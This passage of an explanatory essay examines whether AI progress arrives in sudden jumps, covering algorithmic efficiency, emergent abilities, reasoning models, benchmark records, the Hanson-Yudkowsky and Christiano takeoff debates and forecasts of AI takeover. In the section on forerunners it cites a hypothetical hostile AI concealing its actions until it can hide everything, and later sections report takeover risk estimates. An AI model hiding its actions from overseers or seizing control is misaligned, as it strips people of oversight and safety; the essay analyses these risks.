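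So they looked for improvements that matter more in larger models. The main one was the transformer, an architecture from 2017 that processes a whole passage at once, where an LSTM goes word by word. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at reaching an easy accuracy target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. Extrapolating to the largest models of 2023 gave these results:

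| Change | Efficiency gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352-fold |
| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7-fold |
| Smaller improvements together | 2.6-fold |
| All of them | about 3,360-fold |

The first two changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithms improve less steadily than smooth trends suggest, with long periods of refinement between rare changes of architecture.

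But the transformer's benefit did not all arrive in 2017. By their estimate, its lead over the LSTM grew by about 63% a year as computing power grew 4.1-fold, which means that

efficiency gain ∝ (computing power)^0.35

Each tenfold increase in computing power slightly more than doubled the transformer's advantage. The transformer was a sudden invention, but it produced years of fairly smooth improvement because companies could build larger systems only gradually. Its effect looks more like a change in the rate of progress than a jump, and the public mostly noticed it years later.

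The next large efficiency gain could instead arrive all at once if a company already had the computing power when it found a better architecture. Growth in computing power and better algorithms together have multiplied effective computing power by roughly 9 to 12 each year, depending on the estimate of algorithmic progress. At that rate, another sudden 352-fold gain would equal about two and a half years of recent progress, well below the ten-year threshold for a moderate discontinuity.

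Such an architecture might also be hard to recognise. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an algorithm could do worse than existing ones in small experiments but better in large ones.

Their figures depend on a long extrapolation, since none of their experimental models had more than 29 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), while large language models have many billions. More careful tuning might also have improved the LSTMs. They ran no experiments on training data, which may explain part of the 6.5-fold gap between their total and the earlier 22,000. Another researcher they cite thinks the earlier figure could be about ten times too high, in which case there may be no gap.

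The rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the baseline model. Transformers trained with ever more computing power gain 63% a year in efficiency relative to an LSTM, but nothing relative to another transformer of the same kind. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses test scores instead of accuracy at predicting text in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It estimates that the computing power needed for a given ability falls about sixfold every year. This higher figure is not directly comparable, but it suggests that accuracy at predicting text misses some of the recent improvement.

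If many algorithmic gains appear only in larger models, slower growth in computing power would slow algorithmic progress too. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers this a reason AI progress might not keep accelerating. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with about sixfold in 2023. Progress in capabilities has not slowed with this growth so far.

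### GPT-3 and the dispute over emergent abilities

OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as GPT-2 from the year before. Its accuracy at predicting text improved about as much as the trend from smaller models implied, but some abilities, such as arithmetic, jumped from one model size to the next. A version with 13 billion parameters could add two-digit numbers only about half the time and three-digit numbers less than a tenth of the time. The full model was right 100% of the time with two-digit numbers and 80% with three-digit numbers. Most of the public noticed this progress only when ChatGPT, which used a descendant of GPT-3, appeared in November 2022.

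*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected many such cases. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that no one could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. This seemed a reason to expect dangerous abilities to appear without warning.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps often came from the method of scoring. Suppose an answer has ten symbols and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is correct is

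p¹⁰

If a model's chance p of getting each token right rises from 50% to 80%, 90%, 95% and 99%, the share of ten-token answers it gets entirely right rises from 0.1% to 11%, 35%, 60% and 90%. The share of correct answers seems to start from nothing, although the model was improving all along. "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports that more than 92% of the emergent abilities it examined in one large collection of tests appeared under just two scoring methods, one that required an exact match and one that gave no partial credit on multiple-choice questions. It also describes producing apparent emergence in image models by choosing a suitably harsh score.

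This explained many of the cases but did not remove the practical problem. An invoice with one wrong digit is still wrong, so the harsh score may be the one that matters. Researchers also often found the smooth measure only after the ability had appeared. Later work suggests that some thresholds are real. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found that on certain tasks models did no better than chance until their accuracy at predicting text passed a particular level, even when the scoring gave partial credit.

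Real thresholds can still be predictable. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) gave small models extra training on a task, which made the ability appear earlier. This sometimes let them predict whether ordinary models trained with up to four times as much computing power would have it. At the 4.1-fold growth rate above, that is about a year's warning, but only for people who already know which ability to test.

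### Reasoning models and a change of rate

Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether AI progress had sped up. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each of four measures, then checked how well each curve predicted the later part. For three of the measures, the best prediction came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

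One of the three measures was the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale. Epoch AI later estimated that the best score rose 14 points a year from September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The trend line for reasoning models started about 4.7 points above the one for non-reasoning models, equal to roughly nine months of progress at the older rate. Gundlach and colleagues cite a separate estimate that reasoning was worth a tenfold increase in the computing power used for training. At recent rates of growth, that is about a year of progress, so the two estimates are roughly consistent.

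The faster rate of improvement had a much larger effect than the initial jump. By November 2026, the reasoning trend was about 21 points above the old trend's projection, and less than 5 of those points came from the jump.

The size of the acceleration depends on where the earlier trend starts. Epoch AI's estimate of 6 points a year starts with GPT-4, which scored 126. A version of GPT-3.5 from the same year scored only 113, and leaving out this jump makes the earlier period look slower. Using data going back to December 2021, Epoch AI had previously estimated about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards, which is closer to a doubling.

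The acceleration may also be limited to some kinds of work. The three measures that sped up consist largely of mathematics and programming, where automatic checks make reinforcement learning easier. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to write working code for unusual tasks, without outside tools. Epoch AI had only about a year of scores on this measure from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a modest change.

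METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, uses a different measure. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Wijk, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, estimated a time horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, calculated that time horizons had doubled about every 210 days historically, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. Greenblatt had thought there were reasonably good arguments for a horizon of eight hours by August 2025. Instead, progress was somewhat faster than before, with no very large jumps, even though companies had completed several much bigger training runs.

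The post *METR Time Horizons* put the later rate at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, but predicted that it would fall in 2026 or 2027. Reinforcement learning started as a tiny share of spending on computing power, so companies could increase it much faster than their total budgets, but they can't keep doing so once it becomes a large share. This is a sensible reason to expect some slowing, although the scores from the autumn of 2026 don't show any.

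A doubling of the time horizon may not always represent the same amount of progress, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models got through most of the easier range before reasoning models arrived. If anything, correcting for this makes the earlier progress less impressive and the later acceleration sharper.

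### The record in late 2026

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, beating the record of 169 held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The trend for reasoning models predicted about 168, so Fable 5.2 reached its score about five months early. Its 174 was at the very top of the range that Epoch AI expected to contain 90% of such models.

Bogaart and colleagues called the score notable but "just one data point". Epoch AI fitted the trend to models released up to June, and none released in July or the first half of August set a new record, so part of the gain made up for a slow summer. The scores also change over time. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* first gave Astra 166, three points below its later figure. Still, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra joined Fable 5.2 at the top of the index later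 in November, which makes a fluke less likely. Two models this far above the trend could be the start of another change of rate, but confirming that would take several more releases.

AI may already be contributing to the faster pace. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI.

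The gains are uneven. Astra's first scores were 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same model as Fable 5.2 with fewer restrictions, before its release and judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. Later that month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warned that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

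The update included tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new tests of AI for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that, on Epoch AI's own work, neither model met the standard the organisation expects of an employee. A jump on the index therefore need not mean an equal jump in usefulness, although judgement could also improve quickly once models pass some level that these tests do not reveal.

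### Steady progress and sudden results

Scores rose most dramatically in mathematics. FrontierMath is a set of difficult problems that Epoch AI uses to test models, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, the technology outlet QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had solved 97.6% of a revised version.

This does not require a jump in ability. Epoch AI's statistical models give the chance that a model solves a problem as

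1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the problem's difficulty, and a is how sharply the problem separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose that all Tier 4 problems were equally hard and that ability rose at a constant rate, just fast enough to go from 5% to 97.6% in 14 months. The scores would have been:

| Months after July 2025 | Share solved |
|---|---|
| −12 | 0.02% |
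| −6 | 0.3% |
| 0 | 5% |
| 3 | 18% |
| 6 | 48% |
| 9 | 79% |
| 12 | 94% |
| 14 | 97.6% |

In this example, ability rises by the same amount every month, but the score hardly moves for a year and then climbs from 5% to 79% in nine months. Real problems differ in difficulty, which would make the climb more gradual. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from about 148 to at least 166 over the same 14 months, or roughly 16 points a year, only slightly faster than usual. The test scores probably seemed to jump mostly because the test covered a narrow range of difficulty.

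Open problems have an even sharper threshold, because a problem remains unsolved until someone solves all of it. In 1946, Paul Erdős proposed the unit distance conjecture, a limit on how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that an unreleased OpenAI model disproved it in May 2026 and that nine outside mathematicians verified the result. By July, someone using Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old claim about when one can reverse a system of polynomial equations. Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is very quick to check but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

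OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture followed in October. In November, AI produced the main ideas for a faster way to find the cheapest network connecting a set of points, a problem computer scientists had worked on for decades. There was also an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis that month, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) adds two open problems in black hole physics and a computer-checkable version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took 30 hours to produce. Mathematicians had begun formalising that proof in 2024 and expected it to take years.

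AI used to solve close to zero famous open problems per year, so a jump in that number has no meaningful size relative to the past rate. European star catalogues before Tycho present the same difficulty. The underlying change in AI's ability may have been much smaller than the jump suggests. If researchers try AI on 2,000 open problems and it has a 0.1% chance of solving each, they should expect two successes. If better models raise the chance to 1%, they should expect 20. To specialists who had worked on one of those problems for decades, the solution would seem sudden, even though the models still failed 99% of the time.

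Outsiders also got less warning from public test scores than they might have hoped. The unit distance result came from an unreleased model, four months before a public model nearly completed Tier 4.

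## How forecasters argue from history to AI

Forecasters who agree on AI's record so far can still disagree about how suddenly the next advances will come, because they compare AI with different past events. In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this for weeks in blog posts, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" refers to an AI very quickly improving its own abilities. Both men thought machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century. Hanson gave a less than 1% chance that a single program would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he thought Yudkowsky's estimate was above 10%.

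### Cascades, cycles and insights

Yudkowsky's post *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* describes three ways in which steady effort can produce a sudden result.

In a cascade, one development makes the next one easier. Yudkowsky's main example is human intelligence. Humans and chimpanzees separated only a few million years ago, and by his figures they share 95% of their DNA and differ about fourfold in brain size. Yet only humans build spacecraft. He guessed that a better ability to predict other individuals led to language, then to politics, and then to strong selection for quick wits. On this account, evolution need not have sped up at any point. He admitted that fossils do not show what happened in what order.

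In a cycle, a process feeds on its own output. Yudkowsky's model is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 from layers of graphite and uranium. If each uranium atom that splits causes k more to split on average, then after n rounds one split has led to

kⁿ

splits per round. When k is slightly below 1, the reaction dies away. When k is slightly above 1, it keeps growing until something stops it. Fermi calculated that k would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. With 57 layers in place and the last control rod far enough out, k was 1.0006 and the reaction doubled every two minutes. Fermi let it run for 28 minutes, enough for 14 doublings, or growth of about 16,000-fold. At a k of 0.9994, it would have faded instead.

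An insight is a piece of knowledge that makes many kinds of problems easier to solve, as Newton's calculus did. Evolution can only try designs close to existing ones, but people who understand why a method works can apply it to quite different problems. Yudkowsky expected AI progress to speed up sharply once AI systems could do AI theory themselves.

At that point, the system doing the research would also be the thing it improves. He compared this to reinvesting interest. A $100 bond that pays 10% a year earns $300 over 30 years if the owner spends the interest, and about $1,645 if the owner reinvests it. In his notation, progress stops following

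y = f(t)

and starts following

dy/dt = f(y)

so that its speed depends on how much progress there has already been. This need not lead to an explosion. A compiler (a program that translates code for a machine to run) might make itself 50% faster by processing its own code, and then find nothing more to improve. Yudkowsky thought a self-improving AI would either stall like this or improve explosively, since growth at a pace people could comfortably follow would require just the right degree of diminishing returns.

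The reactor shows a sharp threshold, but it is a poor example of a surprise because Fermi could use theory and measurements to predict which layer would make it critical. AI researchers have no such theory or measurements. One commenter on the post thought Hanson was the one in Fermi's position, because he was making a definite prediction from an established theory. Others objected that a rough comparison between a few historical events is nothing like nuclear physics. Yudkowsky expected AI to be less regular than a reactor, since nobody can make the same software improvement twice.

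### Small improvements and tested ideas

Hanson's favourite counterexample was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, which would help them build still better ones. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart was right about the technology and many years ahead, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are rarely enough, because most tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He later compared minds to cities, which work well because people have got many details right, so no planner could discover a theory of cities and use it to build a suddenly far better one.

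Hanson also thought people could easily invent abstractions that seem to explain a distant future, so they should rely on ones that have already worked on familiar cases. An abstraction keeps some features of a thing and ignores others. For example, a prediction of how hard a hammer hits uses its length and the weight of its head but ignores its colour. Hanson preferred the abstractions of growth economics, which hundreds of researchers had spent decades checking against data. On that basis, he thought AI would speed up the whole world economy, as farming and industry had, without letting one project get far ahead, because information leaks between competitors. He gave a chance of between a quarter and a half that his sequence of growth modes would not continue.

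Yudkowsky replied that a well-tested pattern can fail when its cause changes. Engineers thinking at human speed doubled the density of computer chips about every 18 months. A mind that ran a million times faster would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and it would be odd if its next generation of chips still took 18 months. He also asked which abstractions, tested before humans existed, would have predicted what humans did. Hanson conceded that observers at the time might not have had enough evidence to predict this.

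This is a weakness in Hanson's rule, but it does not make Yudkowsky's alternative reliable. Hanson pointed out that new companies often have plausible plans in which sales explode, yet very few investments of a million dollars ever return billions. Similarly, the many models in which AI growth explodes are little evidence that it will.

### What they made of the rise of science

Yudkowsky counted science among the rare inventions that improve the process of invention itself, so that "everything proceeds faster from there". But he thought science shaped human thinking less deeply than the brain does. Discovering Bayes's theorem, a rule for revising beliefs based on evidence, did not make its discoverer a perfect reasoner, and advising a chimpanzee to test its ideas by experiment would achieve nothing. He expected an AI that could rewrite its own way of thinking to cause a much bigger break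 than science had.

Hanson doubted that a scientific way of thinking had caused the Industrial Revolution. He wrote that this way of thinking had appeared in many times and places and was not particularly useful by itself. As in his work on growth modes, he credited networks of specialists, which he thought could form only when the economy was large and dense enough.

The history fits Hanson somewhat better, since medieval Europeans apparently never repeated Ibn al-Haytham's experiments, and English industry didn't clearly benefit from science until the eighteenth century. But networks can't be the whole explanation, because the new experiments began before the main scientific societies existed.

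Yudkowsky claimed that everything went faster after the Scientific Revolution, but this fits the first hundred years poorly. Scientific output grew no faster than before, and measurements of star positions stopped becoming more accurate. Astronomy and the English economy did eventually improve faster, so science may have sped up progress after a delay of generations. Such a delay would make the Scientific Revolution a poor model for an AI that transforms itself in weeks, but Yudkowsky's case never depended on that comparison. He relied mainly on human evolution and on a feedback loop that he thought had no historical precedent.

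### How the 2008 positions have aged

Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky foresaw large language models. Hanson expected the first human-level machines to be emulations, which are detailed computer copies of particular human brains, but that technology has progressed far less than machine learning. Yudkowsky suspected that a desktop computer of the time could run a roughly human-level mind, whereas companies now fill data centres with chips to train and run their models.

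Yudkowsky listed some outcomes that would count against him. In one, programmers who only partly understand intelligence build a system that does many tasks well but cannot redesign itself, then improve it fairly smoothly to average human ability. He thought this was possible but unlikely, yet it reasonably describes language models up to about 2025. He thought it much less likely that such a system could pass the level of a very clever person and keep improving smoothly without an intelligence explosion, and the next few years should test that.

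Yudkowsky's prediction about generality was closer than Hanson's. Hanson, as Yudkowsky understood him, expected a variety of specialised AIs that would trade skills. Yudkowsky replied that a system able to do biology research about as well as a person would need abilities that also suited it to many other jobs. Today's leading models are general in this way. The finding that two changes account for most of the recent gain in algorithmic efficiency is also some evidence against the view that progress consists mainly of small insights.

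### Christiano's doubling test

Paul Christiano took over the case for gradual progress about ten years later. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he proposed a test to settle the dispute. Takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, counts as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. World output currently takes 20 to 25 years to double, so even a slow takeoff would mean far faster growth than any on record.

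His main reason is that important technologies usually have weaker forerunners. Before anyone can build an incredibly powerful AI, someone will be able to build a slightly worse one that is still valuable enough to be widely used. In terms of investment, he argued that if a company could spend a certain sum on an AI able to take over the world, someone could probably have spent half as much six months earlier on an AI that would transform the economy, and made enormous profits in the meantime.

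AI Impacts checked the test against economic history by looking for times when output doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. The likely cases date from the early millennia of farming, including 10,000 BC to 4,000 BC. Estimates of output that long ago are little better than guesses, so they are weak evidence either way.

Human evolution seems to be a clear counterexample, since nothing between chimpanzees and humans had a tenth of humanity's effect on the world. Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting for science or technology, so a small change could by chance improve them enormously. AI companies, by contrast, are trying to make their systems useful, so they should find such easy improvements early. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares evolution to a company that designs better and better products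 but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it sets one up, sales leap, but a company that cared about profit would not have waited so long. The AI Impacts survey offers some support, because features that few people were trying to improve jumped more often than overall performance did. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

### Forerunners that hardly matter until they suffice

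In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky accepted that powerful AI would have forerunners but denied that they would have a proportionate effect. Fermi's reactor was almost self-sustaining an hour before it became fully so. The Wright brothers built earlier machines, but these were not just slightly slower aeroplanes. No currency a year before Bitcoin had 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. AlphaGo combined mostly familiar techniques but played Go far better than earlier programs.

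Yudkowsky saw two places where Christiano's reasoning could fail. A system with nearly all the right technology might have far less of the ability, and a system with nearly all of the ability might have almost no effect on the world. For example, a hostile AI that could hide only 95% of what it was doing would have a reason to wait to act until it could hide everything. Regulation could also limit the effect of greater ability. If AI designed a vaccine in an hour instead of a day, patients would hardly get it any sooner, because trials and approval take much longer. Yudkowsky therefore expected economic growth to stay near its usual rate until AI was powerful enough to ignore such obstacles, at which point he thought humanity would probably end.

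He also complained that once people know how events turned out, they can always find something that rose smoothly. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* gives the example of an AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. Someone publishes a minor paper about a benchmark in the year it goes from 5 to 15, and the AI transforms society in the year it goes from 66 to 200. Historians later find the right measure and report that progress was steady.

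One of Sempere's critics made the same complaint about studies of past technologies, but it is weaker against Christiano, who named his measure in advance. Choosing examples is a problem for both Yudkowsky and Christiano. Yudkowsky cites Bitcoin, nuclear weapons and AlphaGo, and Christiano cites ships, chess programs and world output. Some of their readers call this kind of exchange "reference class tennis" because each side can always answer the other's analogy with a new one.

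Their disagreement about self-improvement is easier to make precise. Christiano argued that AI that is great at improving itself will come after AI that is mediocre at it. Yudkowsky answered that a reactor with k at 0.999 behaves completely differently from one with k at 1.001, and that the mediocre stage might last a month or an hour. Suppose each improvement to an AI enables it to make k further improvements of the same size. If k is below 1, a single improvement by human researchers eventually leads to a total of

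1 + k + k² + … = 1 / (1 − k)

improvements. The total is 2 when k is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9, and 100 when it is 0.99. So researchers should see AI's contribution grow very large before it becomes self-sustaining. How much warning they get depends on how quickly k rises, which the formula does not say. METR's estimate that Anthropic is now progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, would correspond to a k of roughly 0.5. The model is crude, but it suggests that the mediocre stage has already begun and has lasted longer than an hour.

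### Smooth progress that fails the test

Christiano's test measures how fast the economy changes, not whether AI progress is abrupt. The post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI could improve gradually and still have little effect on the economy until AI was close to transforming it. A commenter on that post worked through a case in which AI can do anything people can do, so total output is human output plus AI output. The table below holds human output at 100 and shows total output if AI output triples every year and if it grows fivefold every year.

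| Year | Total if AI output triples | Total if AI output grows fivefold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101 | 100 |
| 1 | 104 | 100 |
| 2 | 111 | 101 |
| 3 | 133 | 107 |
| 4 | 200 | 133 |
| 5 | 400 | 267 |

Whether AI output triples or grows fivefold each year, total output first doubles within a single year between years 4 and 5. With tripling, total output had already almost doubled over the previous four years, and a little ordinary growth in human output would complete the doubling, so the takeoff counts as slow. With fivefold growth, total output had risen by only a third, so the takeoff counts as fast. AI output follows a smooth exponential curve in both cases, and the dividing line between slow and fast takeoff is at about threefold growth a year.

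Recent trends suggest that AI could be on the fast side of that line. If AI's economic output grew in proportion to both computing capacity and algorithmic efficiency, it would rise at least sevenfold a year at recent rates. It will probably grow more slowly, because much work also depends on factories, laws and people who are slow to change their habits.

A takeoff forecast based on growth in computing power reaches a similar conclusion. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* estimates how long it will take to get from AI that could readily do 20% of the world's cognitive work to AI that could do all of it. If human-level AI arrives this century, the post gives a 10% chance that this will take less than three months, a 25% chance of less than a year, and a 50% chance of less than three years. These times are short partly because AI may automate much of AI research before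 it automates the rest of the economy. The post expects the move from 20% to 100% of AI research itself to be slower, with only a 10% chance of taking less than a year.

Forecasters also disagree about what counts as a "slow" takeoff. In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "slow" for a takeoff that lasts decades or centuries, "moderate" for months or years, and "fast" for minutes to days. Bostrom could easily classify as moderate a takeoff that Christiano would call slow. Governments would then have a few years to respond, less time than many take to pass and enforce a major law.

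### Waiting for a new paradigm

Some researchers think that language models will never match people in general ability and that AI needs a new paradigm, one that differs from today's models as much as those models differ from earlier AI. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks the first generally intelligent systems may use deep learning but will not be language models. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects them to combine deep learning with something else. People often conclude from such views that powerful AI is a long way off.

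Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might work if it learned as the brain does, also expects a new paradigm, but he thinks very little further research would separate its first impressive results from superintelligence. Until those results arrived, he expects the approach would look like a minor academic interest. If he is right, the steady progress of language models doesn't indicate how suddenly the important advance will come, and people should worry more about a jump if they doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence.

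The slow spread of the transformer's benefits is little reassurance about a new method, because companies could run it on the computing power they already have. If the method took few resources to try, its first version would probably be weak, as the first lasers were. But we can't learn from history how long it would take to get from the weak version to the powerful one, and Byrnes believes this time would be short.

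### Estimating the wait with Lindy's law

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, tried in May 2026 to estimate how long a new paradigm might take. He used Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something is likely to last about as long again as it has lasted so far. One can derive it from a single assumption. Suppose the last paradigm arrived a years ago, and today is equally likely to fall anywhere in the gap between it and the next one. Then the fraction of the gap that has already passed is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The wait will be longer than t years only if that fraction is below a / (a + t), so

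chance of waiting longer than t = a / (a + t)

This chance is one half when t = a and three quarters when t = a/3. The table applies the formula to three of the advances on Alexander's list.

| Latest advance | Age in 2026 | 25% chance of the next within | Even chance within | 90% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years | 144 years |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 81 years |
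| Step-by-step reasoning (2024) | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years | 18 years |

Alexander concluded from the first two rows that even someone who believes AI needs another advance as big as deep learning or the transformer should give that advance a 25% chance of arriving within three to five years. Many people who expect language models to be enough think powerful AI will arrive in about the same time.

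The past dates on his list do not count against the formula, and no list of dates could confirm it. If people ask the question at evenly spaced moments in a gap, the formula is right on average however long the gap turns out to be, because some ask early and some ask late. Individual forecasts can still be far off. He dates multi-layer neural networks to 1967, so the next two gaps lasted 43 years and 7 years. A forecaster using the formula in 1976 would have expected deep learning by about 1985, 25 years too early. A forecaster using it in 2009 would have given deep learning only about a 2% chance of arriving the next year, when it did arrive.

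The estimate depends on whether 2026 is a typical moment in the gap, and there is good reason to doubt that. The formula gives a 10% chance of a new paradigm in the next year, but if none had arrived by 2035, it would give only about 5% for the following year. A falling chance makes sense if a long wait shows that the problem is hard, but less so when the number of people working on it keeps growing.

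One could instead measure a paradigm's age by the amount of research done. If yearly research has grown by 23% a year since 2017, as submissions to the NeurIPS conference have, and continues to, the total since 2017 will grow by a third in 14 months and double in about three years. Lindy's law would then give an even chance of a new paradigm within about three years rather than nine. This calculation assumes that discoveries do not get harder to make. Alexander thinks that increasing difficulty and growing numbers of researchers usually cancel out, leaving about the same time between advances, but gaps of 43 and 7 years differ greatly. He expects the next advance to come sooner than Lindy's law predicts.

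The choice of which advances count makes nearly as much difference. If step-by-step reasoning counts as a new paradigm, the median wait falls to two years. The next paradigm also might not be the one that leads to human-level AI, just as multi-layer networks were not in 1967. The estimate is therefore a good reply to the claim that needing a new paradigm proves human-level AI is decades away, but its 25% figure depends too much on these choices to use as a forecast.

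### Where the forecasts stand in late 2026

Christiano now expects events to move very quickly. In November 2026, shortly after joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation, he gave a series of lectures in Toronto. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he began by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would control what happens on Earth, and that a president would be as powerless to stop them as a private citizen would be to stop the US military. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer after whom the lectures are named, gave a similarly grim warning, according to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026).

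Christiano puts the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10% (Constantin, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, 2026). He puts the three-year risk near 50% if AI companies take no proactive steps (EconoTimes, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*, 2026). If both figures rest on the same assumption, they imply a risk of about 25% in each of the second and third years. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gives a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. That is much higher than his 10% for a takeover, so he presumably thinks such an AI might well not seize power, at least at first. He wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft.

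The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, shortened its forecasts on 10 November 2026. Its forecasters all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the update, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave only even odds of it arriving before 2029. The forecasters now put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Their main evidence is that AI already seems to be speeding up research at one company, so they base their forecast on a feedback loop that has started rather than on an unexpected discovery.

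Christiano's warning does not require a jump either, but it fits poorly with his doubling test. Suppose world output grew by 3.7%, its average annual rate between 2000 and 2019, in both 2025 and 2026. It would then have to grow by about 36% in both 2027 and 2028 to double over the four years to the end of 2028. If superintelligent AI arrived within those four years and soon began to double output every year, the takeoff would almost certainly count as fast by his definition, even if AI's abilities had risen smoothly throughout.

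## What the cases share and how AI research differs

People who argue from history tend to rely on one or two favourite events, so this table lists the main cases from earlier centuries alongside two from AI.

| Case | Stagnation beforehand | What caused the change | Jump or change of rate | Who could have foreseen it | Delay to practical effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star positions, 1560s to 1580s | About 1,400 years in Europe | Two rulers paid for new instruments and measurements | Jump, with a faster rate over a century later | Visitors to Kassel, about a decade ahead | About 40 years, until Kepler's tables |
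| Planetary predictions, 1627 | About 1,400 years | Kepler's laws and Tycho's data | Jump | Readers of Kepler, 18 years ahead | A century or more outside astronomy |
| Methods of studying nature, 1543 to 1687 | Centuries | Disputed | New methods over generations, no clear break in output | Probably no one | A century or more for industry |
| English productivity, from 1600 | At least 350 years | Disputed | Change of rate | Probably no one | Wages still lagged in 1800 |
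| Explosives, 1945 | 1,100 years of very slow gains | Energy from the atomic nucleus | Jump | A few physicists, some years ahead | Weeks |
| Passenger speed across the Atlantic, 1919 | None | Aeroplanes gained enough range | Jump | Anyone following aeroplanes | About 20 years, until regular flights |
| Superconductors, 1987 | 75 years of slow gains | A new class of material | Jump, then a short burst | Physicists, months ahead | More than a decade |
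| Deep learning, 2012 | A few years on some tests | Many-layered networks on graphics chips | Small jump, then faster progress | Few people outside the field | A few years |
| Reasoning models, 2024 | None | Training on problems with checkable answers | Small jump, then about twice the rate | Mainly the companies building them | Months |

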